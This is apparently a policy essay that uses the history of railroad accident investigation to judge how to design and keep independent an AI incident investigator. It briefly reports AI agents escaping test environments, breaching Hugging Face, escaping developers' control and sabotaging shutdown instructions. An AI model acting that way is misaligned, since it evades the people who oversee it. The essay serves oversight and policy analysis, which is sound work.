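The last column includes people hit at highway crossings, so it is not comparable with the earlier count of employees and passengers. The collision and derailment columns are roughly comparable, but they do not fit well with a steady benefit from investigation. In 1918, after seven years of inquiries, collisions and derailments killed 789 people, almost as many as in an average year before the inquiries began. Four years later they killed 337. The end of the wartime traffic rush explains such a sudden drop better than inspectors' reports do.

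The evidence that the inquiries improved safety is somewhat better for head-on and rear-end collisions, which the inspectors covered most thoroughly. From 1918 to mid-1921 they investigated 3.8 percent of these collisions, which had caused 87 percent of the deaths. Railroads had about 1,190 such collisions a year in that period, a third fewer than the average for the rest of 1906 to 1921, and annual deaths were 29 percent lower. However, railroads had been adding block signals throughout, which probably explains much of the improvement.

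A reasonable guess is that the inquiries account for a quarter of the fall in collision and derailment deaths, from 833 a year to 337 in 1922. That would be about 125 lives a year, or 5 percent of the whole improvement. The quarter is a judgment, and the figures are also consistent with half or double that share. Even half, about 60 lives a year, would be a good result for an office with a few dozen inspectors.

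### The coupler law as a comparison

The effect of the compulsory coupler law is much easier to see. The table shows the calculation for deaths in coupling accidents, using McChord's figures. A ton-mile is one ton of freight carried one mile.

| | 1893 | 1911 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees killed | 433 | 209 | Down 52 percent |
| Cars and locomotives | 1.3 million | 2.4 million | Up 85 percent |
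| Deaths per million cars and locomotives | 433 ÷ 1.3 = 333 | 209 ÷ 2.4 = 87 | Down 74 percent |
| Freight carried, in ton-miles | 93.6 billion | 253.8 billion | Up 171 percent |
| Deaths per billion ton-miles | 4.6 | 0.8 | Down 82 percent |

McChord gave the improvement per million cars and locomotives as more than 85 percent, but that figure combines deaths and injuries. Injuries were far more numerous, so the total mostly reflects them.

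Inspection seems to have mattered as well as the law itself, since a coupler only protects a brakeman if it works. Inspectors found 311.87 defective cars in every 1,000 they examined in 1904 and 44.63 in 1911, a fall of 86 percent. (A scanned text of McChord's address misprints the first figure as 811.87, which does not fit the reduction of 267.24 that he gives.)

McChord's comparison still overstates the law's effect, because 1893 was a bad year to start from. McDonald (1993) reprints yearly figures in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* for trainmen, a narrower group than McChord's employees. Coupling accidents killed 310 trainmen in 1893, or 1.73 per 1,000. The rate fell to 1.13 in 1894, a slump year, when the law's first deadline for couplers was still four years away. By 1908 it was 0.70, so more than half of the 15-year decline came in the first year. Some railroads were also fitting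 automatic couplers before Congress acted, and 0.3 million of the 1.3 million cars and locomotives already had them in 1893.

The drop in injuries is more convincing because it came around the time the law took full effect, in August 1900. Coupling accidents injured 28 of every 1,000 trainmen in 1899 and 11 in 1901, even though the new reporting law of 1901 should, if anything, have raised the count.

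Between 1895 and 1901, by Aldrich's figures, trainmen's death rate from coupling fell 35 percent, while their death rate from all other causes rose 25 percent. A slump or a general improvement in management would probably have moved both rates in the same direction. In Britain, which did not require automatic couplers, the coupling death rate for similar workers fell only 11 percent in those years. No comparison this clear exists for the accident inquiries, which covered many causes and recommended many remedies, most of them adopted gradually or not at all.

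Fact-finding deserves some of the credit for the coupler law, though. Aldrich writes that the Commission's first accident statistics, published in 1889 and 1890, showed how dangerous coupling was, and that Congress passed the law in response. An investigator's biggest effect may come through legislation years later, which a count of accepted recommendations could miss.

### Rival explanations

A change in employers' liability probably saved more lives than the inquiries did. In 1908 Congress made it much easier for injured railroad employees and their families to win damages. Aldrich estimates that this increased a railroad's cost for a worker's death from perhaps $200 to $2,000. At the 1910 death toll, that would have raised the yearly bill from about $0.8 million to $7.6 million, compared with around $10 million a year in property losses from collisions and derailments. The liability law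 also gave managers a reason to prevent the common accidents that killed one person at a time, which federal inspectors seldom investigated.

The liability law can't explain the fall in deaths in 1908, which came too soon, but it fits the long decline that followed. Aldrich thinks that this law and the states' workers' compensation laws mattered far more than the later federal equipment rules, which were "probably modestly beneficial" but dealt with rather minor risks. Higher accident costs led companies to hire safety engineers and set up committees. The "Safety first" campaigns are therefore partly a result of the liability law, and treating them as a wholly separate explanation would count some of the law's benefit twice.

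The steel industry had no federal accident investigator, but its death rate fell 68 percent between 1910–13 and 1937–39, from 0.40 to 0.13 per million hours worked. The death rate for railroad employees fell by the same percentage in less time. Compensation laws and company safety programs operated in both industries, so railroads would probably have achieved a large part of their improvement without any inquiries.

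Coal mining provides better evidence that investigation can improve safety. Congress founded the Bureau of Mines in 1910 to study mine safety, and the Bureau, like the Commission's accident inspectors, could not order changes. Underground safety improved only modestly overall, but explosions became less common, which Aldrich credits to technologies that the Bureau developed. But six explosions still killed 276 miners in 1940, and Congress introduced federal mine inspection the next year.

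Investment and traffic also changed. Railroads bought signals and steel cars. They also ran heavier trains, so they needed fewer trains for the same freight, which reduced the chances of a collision. Freight carried per trainman rose by about 80 percent between 1893 and 1911, while the distance that trains ran per trainman fell slightly.

Historians disagree about how much the early safety laws reduced deaths. The *Historical Industry and Safety Overview* attributes the lower death rate of the 1920s "in large part" to these laws, including the Accident Reports Act, but does not estimate the effect of each. Aldrich's emphasis on accident costs is more persuasive because it explains why deaths also fell in industries that the laws did not cover.

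Aldrich's account still allows for the inquiries having had some effect. Williams-Searle's review of Aldrich's book *Death Rode the Rails* describes what the book calls volunteerism, in which railroads made modest safety improvements to show good faith when a government threatened to regulate them. Published investigations could have helped sustain that threat. But volunteerism also followed public outrage, which concentrated on spectacular wrecks and overlooked what the review calls the "little accident". The Commission chose its cases in much the same way. Williams-Searle also criticizes Aldrich for neglecting the railroad unions, which hired lobbyists and pressed for safety laws. If that criticism is right, workers deserve some of the credit usually given to companies and the government.

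The later record is weaker evidence that the inquiries improved safety. Death rates for railroad workers fell by about 5 percent a year from the 1920s to the mid-1950s, then rose for roughly two decades. Derailments increased rapidly in the 1960s as railroads lost money and put off track maintenance. The Commission could investigate accidents until Congress moved its safety work to the new Department of Transportation in the late 1960s, so publishing causes clearly wasn't enough when companies were short of money. In 1970 Congress extended federal control to nearly every aspect of railroad safety. Hagley's *Back on Track American Railroad Accidents and Safety 1965-2015*, an introduction to an interview with Aldrich about a later book, says that he credits the eventual recovery to economic deregulation, which left railroads with enough money to fix their problems, and to federal safety regulation.

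### Britain before and after Armagh

Britain relied on advice for much longer than the United States. In 1840 Parliament set up a railway inspectorate staffed with army engineers, who investigated accidents and published their findings. They could delay the opening of an unsafe new line, but on existing lines they mostly had to persuade companies to make changes. By the 1870s they were pressing for the block system, for signals and switches linked so that they could not conflict, and for continuous brakes, which work on every carriage of a train. Parliament made companies publish how much of this equipment they had installed, and the larger companies installed a great deal of it.

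Other companies lagged behind. On June 12, 1889, a crowded excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh, in what is now Northern Ireland. The crew divided it to take the front half ahead, and the rear carriages ran back down the hill into the next train. About 80 people died, many of them children. The railway separated trains by time instead of using the block system, and its brakes did not come on automatically when the crew divided the train. The inspectors had long warned against both. Within three months Parliament gave the government power to order the block system and automatic continuous brakes on passenger lines.

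British railroads were safer to work on than American ones, even when British inspectors could mostly only advise. In 1889, 1.14 of every 1,000 British railroad workers were killed, compared with 2.67 in the United States. But Aldrich attributes much of the gap to geography and economics. American railroads carried mainly freight, which was more dangerous to handle, over long, lightly built lines with few signals. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the inspectors made British railroads safer.

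The effect of compulsion is also hard to isolate. The death rate for British trainmen fell from 4.26 per 1,000 in 1889 to 2.21 in 1901, while the American rate fell only from 8.52 to 7.35. But the new British law mainly concerned passenger trains, and the British figures include shunters, who moved freight cars in yards. The stronger argument for the law is that the Armagh accident happened on a railway that had not followed the inspectors' advice.

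### What counts as an adopted recommendation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the closest modern American equivalent of the Commission's accident inspectors, and it is independent of the regulators it advises. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) states that recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. That rate seems very high, given that the recommendations are not binding.

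The Federal Railroad Administration, however, had fully implemented only five of the 81 recommendations that the NTSB made to it from 2015 through 2024, according to Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025), reporters at the University of Maryland's Howard Center for Investigative Journalism. That rate, 6 percent, was the lowest of any regulator in the Department of Transportation.

Most of the gap comes from what each side counts. The NTSB's 82 percent leaves out open recommendations, so a recipient that keeps promising to act does not lower the rate. In 2025 the NTSB closed five recommendations to the Federal Railroad Administration as acceptable and none as unacceptable, which would be 100 percent by the same method. Another 38 were still open with a response the NTSB considered unacceptable. The Howard Center's method understates compliance, since a recommendation from late 2024 had been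 open for only about a year. A spokesman for the railroad administration said it was acting or planning to act on more than 70 percent of its 102 open recommendations.

Adopting one of the declined recommendations might have prevented a fatal derailment. After a train carrying vinyl chloride derailed at Muldraugh, Kentucky, in 1980, partly because of a badly worn rail, the NTSB asked the Federal Railroad Administration to limit how worn a rail could be before a railroad had to replace it. A study the agency sponsored in 1998 found that limits would improve safety, but the agency still set none. In 2021 an Amtrak train derailed near Joplin, Montana, killing three people. The NTSB found that its proposed limits would have required the railroad to replace the rail involved, according to the version of the Howard Center's article in the insurance magazine Carrier Management.

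The campaign for positive train control took even longer. *A Brief Overview of Legislation and Regulation Leading to Positive Train Control* traces it to a 1969 collision at Darien, Connecticut. In 1970 the NTSB advised the Federal Railroad Administration to study whether it could require automatic train control where passenger trains had to meet other trains. The NTSB put the technology on its first Most Wanted List in 1990. In 1997, after a collision in Maryland, it asked for the technology to be required on every line with commuter or intercity passenger trains. The Federal Railroad Administration replied that the technology had to become more affordable. In 2004 it told Congress that the costs outweighed the direct safety benefits.

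Congress required the system in 2008, after several deadly accidents, including one in California that killed 25 people. The law set a deadline of 2015, which Congress extended after railroads lobbied for more time. The railroads fully complied by the end of 2020, 50 years after the system was first recommended and 12 years after the law, which had itself taken 38 years.

The NTSB counts 154 accidents it investigated between 1969 and 2019 that positive train control could have prevented. They killed 300 people and injured 6,800. That is a serious loss, but it averages about six deaths a year, which makes the regulator's doubts about cost easier to understand. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* notes that the system does nothing for trespassers or for people at highway crossings. It is also a little unfair to blame the regulator for the full 50 years, since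 the 1970 recommendation was only for a study.

In January 2021 the NTSB announced that it would close three of its recommendations on the system as "acceptable action" (NTSB, 2021). These recommendations count as successes in the adoption rate, though by then the railroads concerned were complying with a law.

### Measures an AI investigator could publish

An investigator of AI incidents should decide what it will measure before it starts work, because choosing the dates or denominators later can easily change the result, as the railroad figures show. Three measures would cover most of what the public needs to know.

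| Measure | Calculation | Main way it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response time | Days from the incident to its detection, to the first outside notice, to the published findings and to a tested fix | Leaving out unfinished cases hides the slowest ones |
| Recommendations adopted | Share of all recommendations issued in a given year that companies had carried out one and three years later | Easy recommendations raise the share |
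| Repeat incidents | Incidents with a cause the investigator had already reported, per million tasks that AI agents perform | Companies that search harder find more |

The investigator should publish the typical response time and the slowest cases, including its own. The NTSB already lists investigations that it has not completed or that have taken longer than 12 months. An AI investigator could do the same for recommendations, naming each developer that has not replied.

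The share of recommendations adopted should be calculated from all those made in a given year, including any the investigator hasn't closed. A recommendation should count as adopted only after someone has tested the change. The investigator should also record how many developers already had the safeguard, or had firm plans for it, when the recommendation was made. Otherwise the investigator could take credit for a trend that was already under way, as the Commission could have done with steel cars. Changes required by law should be listed separately.

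Safety improvements made without a formal recommendation are harder to attribute to an investigation. In 2025, the NTSB reported 356 such "safety actions" that followed its work, but its definition also covers actions that begin independently of an investigation, so the total is a poor measure of influence. An investigator of AI incidents could ask the company to explain in writing what prompted each change, and publish the answer.

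The number of repeat incidents is the measure closest to what matters, but it should be compared with how much AI systems are used. Suppose incidents double from 10 to 20 a year while the number of tasks rises from 10 million to 40 million. The risk per task has halved, but twice as many people may have been harmed. The investigator should publish both the number of incidents and the rate per task. Tasks also vary a lot in length and danger, just as a railroad journey could be 5 miles or 500, so it would help to count separately the tasks in which an agent can change outside systems.

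Small incident counts will be a problem for years. If a type of failure causes six incidents the year before a recommendation and three the year after, the recommendation may have worked, or the company may have been lucky. Even if the average stayed at six a year, three or fewer incidents would occur by chance in about 15 percent of years. The investigator should combine several years of data before claiming success.

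To correct for changes in companies' monitoring, the investigator could search a random sample of transcripts from every large developer in the same way each year. It could then compare the trend in the failure its recommendation addressed with the trend in one it did not address. If agents stop escaping from tests while other misbehavior stays as common as before, the recommendation probably helped, for the same reason that the fall in coupling deaths is good evidence for the coupler law.

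## Keeping the investigator independent

An investigator will sometimes have to publish findings that embarrass a company, a regulator or a president, so it needs some protection from all three. The Commission was well protected from the railroads but less so from its own interests, because it set freight rates, enforced safety laws and investigated wrecks involving equipment it had ordered railroads to install.

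### Six tests, applied to the Commission

Almost every investigating body calls itself independent, so it helps to break independence into questions that a reader can answer from the body's statute, budget and staff list. The grades below are rough and cover 1911 to about 1930.

| Test | Question | The Commission | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment and removal | Who picks the investigators, and who can dismiss them? | The President nominated commissioners for fixed terms and the Senate confirmed them | Good |
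| Budget | Who can cut off the money? | Congress, every year; the railroads paid none of it | Fair |
| Choice of cases | Can anybody stop an inquiry? | It could investigate any serious accident, but it had few inspectors | Good |
| Expertise | Do its own staff understand the evidence? | Inspectors knew railroad work; some research depended on the companies | Fair |
| Control of publication | Who can delay or change a report? | Only the Commission | Good |
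| Separation from regulation | Could an honest finding embarrass the investigator? | Yes, over rates, enforcement and train control | Poor |

The 1887 law barred commissioners from owning railroad stock or bonds or working for a railroad, and it allowed only a bare majority to come from one party. The President could remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A railroad that disliked a report could complain to Congress but could not easily get anyone fired.

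Setting rates gave the Commission a less obvious conflict of interest. In February 1911, four months before accident investigations began, it refused the eastern and western railroads a general increase in freight rates. A railroad that an inspector later criticized for old signals or wooden cars could answer that the Commission had kept it short of money. This was often an excuse, but the Commission was badly placed to judge, since agreeing would have meant admitting that one of its own decisions had contributed to a wreck.

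Giving the Commission both jobs also exposed safety policy to unrelated disputes. John Esch, the commissioner who had argued hardest for train control, lost his seat in March 1928 when the Senate refused to confirm him for another term. Senators from southern coal states were angry about his vote on freight rates for coal. Eight months later the Commission stopped ordering railroads to install more train control, though it might well have done so even if Esch had stayed.

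### When the Commission's own remedy failed

The hardest test of the Commission's independence was a wreck in which train control did not work. In 1922, the Commission had ordered 49 railroads, including the Chicago & North Western, to install it. On October 23, 1942, a Chicago & North Western express-mail train ran into the back of a freight train near Council Bluffs, Iowa, at about 60 miles an hour, injuring 11 people.

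The Interstate Commerce Commission's *Investigation No. 2659* (1943) describes a continuous signal system that used an indicator in the locomotive's cab. The line had no signals beside the track except at interlockings, where trains could change or cross tracks. The indicator should have changed from green to red over yellow about 13,000 feet behind the train ahead, and the equipment should have held the express to 23 miles an hour from there. The indicator stayed green. The engineer saw the caboose when it was about 1,200 feet away, and braking slowed the express only from 70 to 60 miles an hour.

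The freight crew had also broken the rules by neither clearing the track before the express was due nor sending back a warning. A dispatcher had told them the express was about an hour late, and crews on that line commonly kept going in such cases. The flagman said he gave no warning because he was depending on the train control. Rudd, the signal engineer, had worried about enginemen relying on the device, but not about flagmen doing so.

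Tests showed no fault in the equipment beside the track. On the locomotive, a relay was set to respond to too weak a current, and magnetized wheels could induce a stray current strong enough to operate it. But the investigators could not get the stray current to produce a false green, so this explanation was plausible but unproved.

The Commission passed the most obvious part of this test. It named the failure of train control as a cause ahead of the broken rules, though it could easily have put the crew first. It recommended that the railroad install trackside signals, fit cab signals that met a Commission order of April 1939, and enforce its operating rules.

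However, the report addressed all three recommendations to the railroad. It did not discuss whether the Commission should have let trains run at 70 miles an hour without trackside signals as a backup. It also did not explain why, three and a half years after the 1939 order, these locomotives still lacked cab signals that met it, or say whether federal inspectors had ever checked the relay's setting. An outside investigator would probably have raised these questions and could have sent the Commission a recommendation. This kind of conflict of interest is hard to detect because a report can be incomplete even when all its findings are correct.

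### Standards that the industry wrote

Railroads also influenced what counted as a fault by writing some of the standards that inspectors enforced. Under the coupler law of 1893, Congress let the American Railway Association choose the standard height of drawbars, but if the association did not agree on one within 90 days, the Commission would set it. The association chose 34½ inches above the rails, with up to 3 inches of variation. Outsiders could check the height with a ruler, and no company gained from a poorly chosen standard.

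Brake maintenance was different because a weaker rule saves money. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, a 1958 law directed the Commission to adopt the Association of American Railroads' rules on installing, maintaining and repairing power brakes. The Commission could change them only after a hearing and "solely for the purpose of achieving safety". The law made the rules binding, which helped employees on any railroad that had been ignoring them, and the safety condition kept railroads from getting a rule relaxed just to cut costs. But the original rules came from the companies that paid for the maintenance. Three unions seeking stronger brake requirements in 1929 had to petition the Commission.

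There are good practical reasons to use industry experts. They know which rules crews can follow in winter and which equipment breaks, and companies are less likely to fight a standard that their own engineers wrote. Industry experts also don't always favor the industry, as the two who worked on the 1907 block-signal study showed.

An investigator risks treating the industry's rules as the definition of safe conduct. At Western Springs, an inquiry that only checked compliance would have blamed the flagman and not questioned the rule that required the signal operator to report the track clear too early.

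In September 2026 OpenAI said that the largest AI developers were working on a standards body (eNCA, *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount*, 2026). Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the head of the task force may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require government involvement.

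Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy organizations disagree. The day after OpenAI's statement, they asked Senate leaders to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards and to require independent audits. They argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

The railroad examples suggest dividing the work between companies and the government. Companies could reasonably write a common format for activity logs because, as with drawbar height, everybody benefits from a match and outsiders can see whether it works. The severity score at which a company must report an incident is more like brake maintenance, because every company would save trouble by setting it high. The government should therefore set the score, after hearing from the companies. It should also set a deadline after which it will write the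 log format itself if the companies can't agree.

### Why Congress split investigation from regulation

Congress created the Department of Transportation in 1966, and the following year the Federal Railroad Administration took over the Commission's rail safety work. The NTSB began in 1967 as an accident investigator inside the new department. Aviation had a similar history, since the board that investigated air crashes had also regulated fares and routes.

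This first separation was incomplete. The NTSB decided its own findings, but it relied on the department for money and administrative support, and many of its recommendations went to other parts of that department. Congress removed the NTSB from the department in 1974 through the Independent Safety Board Act, reasoning that an investigator had to be able to criticize any federal agency and so had to be "totally separate and independent" from all of them. The act also required the NTSB to evaluate how well the government's transportation safety agencies worked, which it could not have done credibly from inside the department.

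Separating accident investigation from routine inspection had drawbacks. Before the split, the Commission could send its routine inspectors to a nearby wreck, as it did at Stamford. The Federal Railroad Administration now does the routine inspections and still investigates many accidents itself, so the country pays for two sets of railroad investigators.

The larger loss was the Commission's power to issue orders based on its own accident files, as it did for train control in 1922. The NTSB has to persuade another agency to act, and the Federal Railroad Administration has been slow to carry out the NTSB's recommendations. Acting quickly has drawbacks too, as the Commission's hasty second train control order showed.

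Independence gave the NTSB the freedom to say that the regulator was wrong. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Congress considered a bill in response, the ALERT Act. NTSB (2026) publicly told lawmakers that it could not support the bill as written, partly because it would not require many aircraft to carry equipment that warns pilots of nearby traffic. In a simulation, that equipment gave the airline crew its first warning 59 seconds before the collision. The Federal Aviation Administration had never required it, although the NTSB had asked before. If one agency had been both regulator and investigator, its investigators would have been criticizing their own employer's decision.

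The NTSB is still less independent than its statute suggests. President Trump removed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect such officials from dismissal. A president could also put pressure on the agency without firing anyone, by limiting its funding and hiring. NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) reports that departures and a hiring freeze cut its staff from 445 to 416 in about a year, while it was working on more than 1,300 new domestic accidents and incidents. The agency also asked for $42 million to move its headquarters and warned that without the money it would have to cut safety staff significantly. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to punish the NTSB.

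The NTSB is also not entirely separate from enforcement. It hears appeals from pilots and mariners whose certificates the regulators have suspended or revoked, so it reviews some enforcement decisions, though it does not make them.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board, the closest recent American attempt at a safety board for computers, lasted about three years. The Biden administration created it within the Department of Homeland Security in 2022. Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon* describes its members as a mix of federal officials and private experts who had reviewed, among other things, the Log4Shell software flaw and the 2023 compromise of Microsoft Exchange mailboxes.

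On January 20, 2025, the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, immediately ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. One of those committees, the Cyber Safety Review Board, was then investigating how a Chinese government-backed group known as Salt Typhoon had hacked nine American telecommunications companies. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Huffman cited the misuse of resources and a focus on national security in his memo. The second reason is odd because the hack was itself a national security matter.

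The order covered all the department's committees, so it is poor evidence that anyone wanted to stop the Salt Typhoon review in particular. But the review stopped anyway, which is the practical objection to letting a department dismiss its investigators at will. A dismissed member told Axios that the board had needed a few years to settle how it investigated (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). A former member expected any successors to start the review from scratch, although they would have interview notes.

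In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who had served on other committees at the department, predicted that the longer-lasting effect would be replacements who tell the department whatever it wants to hear. He was writing as an angry former adviser, but the incentive he describes is real, because anyone who accepts a seat now knows that the department dismissed the previous members.

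The board could not subpoena evidence, and because an executive order had created it, a later president could abolish it without Congress. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published in November, describes a bill that would at least give a successor board a basis in law.

### The bodies that receive AI incidents now

The White House's Super Intelligence Force does worse on most of the tests. It has no statutory authority or budget, and it answers to the President and his chief of staff (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its four leaders also run other parts of the government. The task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's own science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

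The group's roles conflict more sharply than the Commission's did. Andrew Ferguson, one of its four leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission and has opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the research nonprofit METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. Emil Michael, the defense undersecretary who is building the reporting system, works for a department that also buys and uses AI. So a company that reports an escape is reporting to a group whose leaders include a law enforcer with an open case and an official from a large potential customer. In October the leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action," Stan reported. This may well lead companies to promptly report incidents they expect to become public anyway, but it seems less likely to produce candid accounts of near misses.

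Control of publication is another weak point. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the administration agreed with leading developers on a framework for reviewing models and kept it private, which annoyed smaller companies. A government that keeps its rules confidential may do the same with an investigator's findings.

California's Office of Emergency Services has no such conflict. It mainly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods, and the state's attorney general enforces the AI law. But the governor can remove its director at will, and the law has the office receive and summarize reports without giving it power to investigate them, so its lack of a conflict means little.

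The EU AI Office most resembles the old Commission. It belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. The office gets some outside expertise from a panel of independent scientists, who can alert it to risks. OpenAI told EU authorities when its agents breached Hugging Face, but, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out, the EU's rules don't require an independent external investigation of such an incident. If a model causes harm after the AI Office has accepted its developer's safety measures, the office will be in the same position as the old Commission after Council Bluffs.

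| Test | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board, to January 2025 | White House task force | California Office of Emergency Services | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment and removal | President and Senate; protection from removal now doubtful | Department could dismiss members at will | President alone | Governor can dismiss the director | Officials of the European Commission |
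| Budget | Congress, yearly | From its department | None of its own | State budget | From the European Commission |
| Choice of cases | Law names many; it selects others | Board or department | Whatever leaders choose | Cannot investigate | Its own choice |
| Expertise | Own engineers | Officials and private experts | Borrowed | Emergency management | Own staff and science panel |
| Publication | Its own decision | Through the department | White House | Yearly summary without names | European Commission |
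| Separate from regulation | Almost entirely | Mostly | No | Yes | No |

None of the last four would have matched the Commission of 1911 on both appointment and publication. They also share a problem that arises before any of the six tests applies. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI system escapes its limits.

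### Hiring from the companies under investigation

The Commission could hire someone who had worked for one railroad to investigate another, since there were hundreds of railroads and more than a million railroad employees. An agency investigating AI incidents would have a much smaller pool to hire from. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, and suggests that because there are so few, a government team could assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

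That team would have trouble recruiting. Most federal salaries are capped below $200,000, and experienced researchers at these companies can earn several times as much. An executive order from June 2026 directed the government's personnel office to open more hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists within 60 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). This should help with incidents that involve hacking, but it does less to find people who can tell whether a flaw in training caused an agent's behavior.

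Some recruits will therefore have to come from the developers, and many will own shares in them. A rule like the 1887 ban on owning railroad stock would work here if the government let recruits sell their shares over a few months without a large tax bill. Investigators should also stay out of cases involving a recent employer. The number excluded from a case would depend on how recruits are spread among developers as well as how many there are. If 15 of an office's 20 technical staff came from five developers in equal numbers, an incident at one of them would exclude only 3 people. If 10 of the 20 came from a single company, an incident there would exclude half the office.

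Excluding a developer's former employees from an investigation still leaves staff who came from its competitors, and they may be too harsh. The Cyber Safety Review Board faced this problem when it reviewed Microsoft. Its deputy chair worked for Google, so another member filled that role for the review. Future jobs may influence investigators more than past ones do. Someone who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to write gently about it now. A waiting period of a year or two before investigators could take such jobs would reduce this problem, though it would also deter some applicants.

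Investigators will also need AI models to search the evidence, since nobody can read hundreds of millions of transcripts. If they used the developer's own model, a flaw in it could hide the behavior they were looking for. They should use at least one model from another company and check a random sample by hand.

### Developers as parties to the inquiry

The developer has to take part in an inquiry, because nobody else can explain how it trained the model. Under its long-standing party system, the NTSB invites the companies, unions and agencies involved in an accident to supply technical staff, who help gather facts and may submit proposed findings. The NTSB excludes lawyers and people who represent insurers or claimants, and its own staff do the analysis without the parties.

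The NTSB can also remove a party from an investigation for misbehaving. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from its inquiry into a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot driving system, after Tesla publicly blamed the driver while the investigation was under way. (Tesla said it had withdrawn.) Parties learn facts early and can correct mistakes before publication, so removal is a useful sanction for an investigator that can't impose fines.

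After an AI incident, the developer's engineers could set up the original model and explain its logs, but investigators should choose the tests and record every run, including failed ones. Otherwise the developer could rerun the model until it got a reassuring result and hand over only that. The developer should be allowed to comment on factual errors in a draft report, and investigators should publish those comments beside the final version so that readers can see what changed.

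The investigation also needs to include the business that ran the agent and any outside victim, since they may hold evidence that the developer lacks. Employees need a place too, and they are the easiest to forget. If the company blames an engineer's system prompt for the incident, the engineer should be able to bring a representative whom the company did not choose and to speak to investigators without a manager present.

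## Judging proposals for an AI investigation authority

In 1910 Congress gave the Commission power to find out why trains crashed but no power to order a remedy. Most of the AI bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would instead make companies report incidents, and some would let a cabinet secretary shut off a dangerous model, but they would not make anyone responsible for finding out why an incident happened and publishing the answer. Two bills, from September and November, would create a board to do this.

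### What the proposals would do

A bill by Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, is the closest match to the 1910 Act. It would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations that could subpoena witnesses and review cyberattacks by AI agents (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The board could also examine near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight. It would have its own engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts, and it would not assign legal fault.

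The main weakness of Markey's bill is that its board would review only hacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. The board might have been unable to review the false tip to the Philadelphia police or the 20 visa applications, because neither was a hack.

The bipartisan November bill would create a cyber and AI review board. DiMolfetta linked it to a series of technology outages, so its scope may be wider than Markey's. Four Democratic senators had earlier asked for the return of the disbanded Cyber Safety Review Board, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

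A new board's value will depend heavily on who can start an inquiry. The Department of Homeland Security's draft law, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), would have let the President or the secretary convene the board at will, but its own members would have needed a two-thirds vote. On a board of 15, six members could have blocked an inquiry that the secretary did not want.

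Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a more detailed bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Losing control of a model would count even if nobody was harmed, so the threshold would be much lower than California's. The fine would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count separately, much as it did for a late railroad report.

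The Under Secretary would have to review every developer's report but could not issue subpoenas. The bill relies instead on private auditors and verifiers, who would have access to records, systems and staff. Each large developer would hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also retain a government-licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough.

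Under the licensing rules, the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to be poorly protected, unless the verifier had found the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. Verifiers would therefore have a good reason to put recommendations in writing. They would also have a reason to recommend far too much, since they could lose their license for omitting a recommendation but would risk little by making an unnecessary one.

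The FRONTIER Act also has an emergency power, described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

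The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give DHS a similar power. Companies would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. They would have 15 days to report incidents such as ten deaths, $100 million in economic damage, a loss of control, or a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

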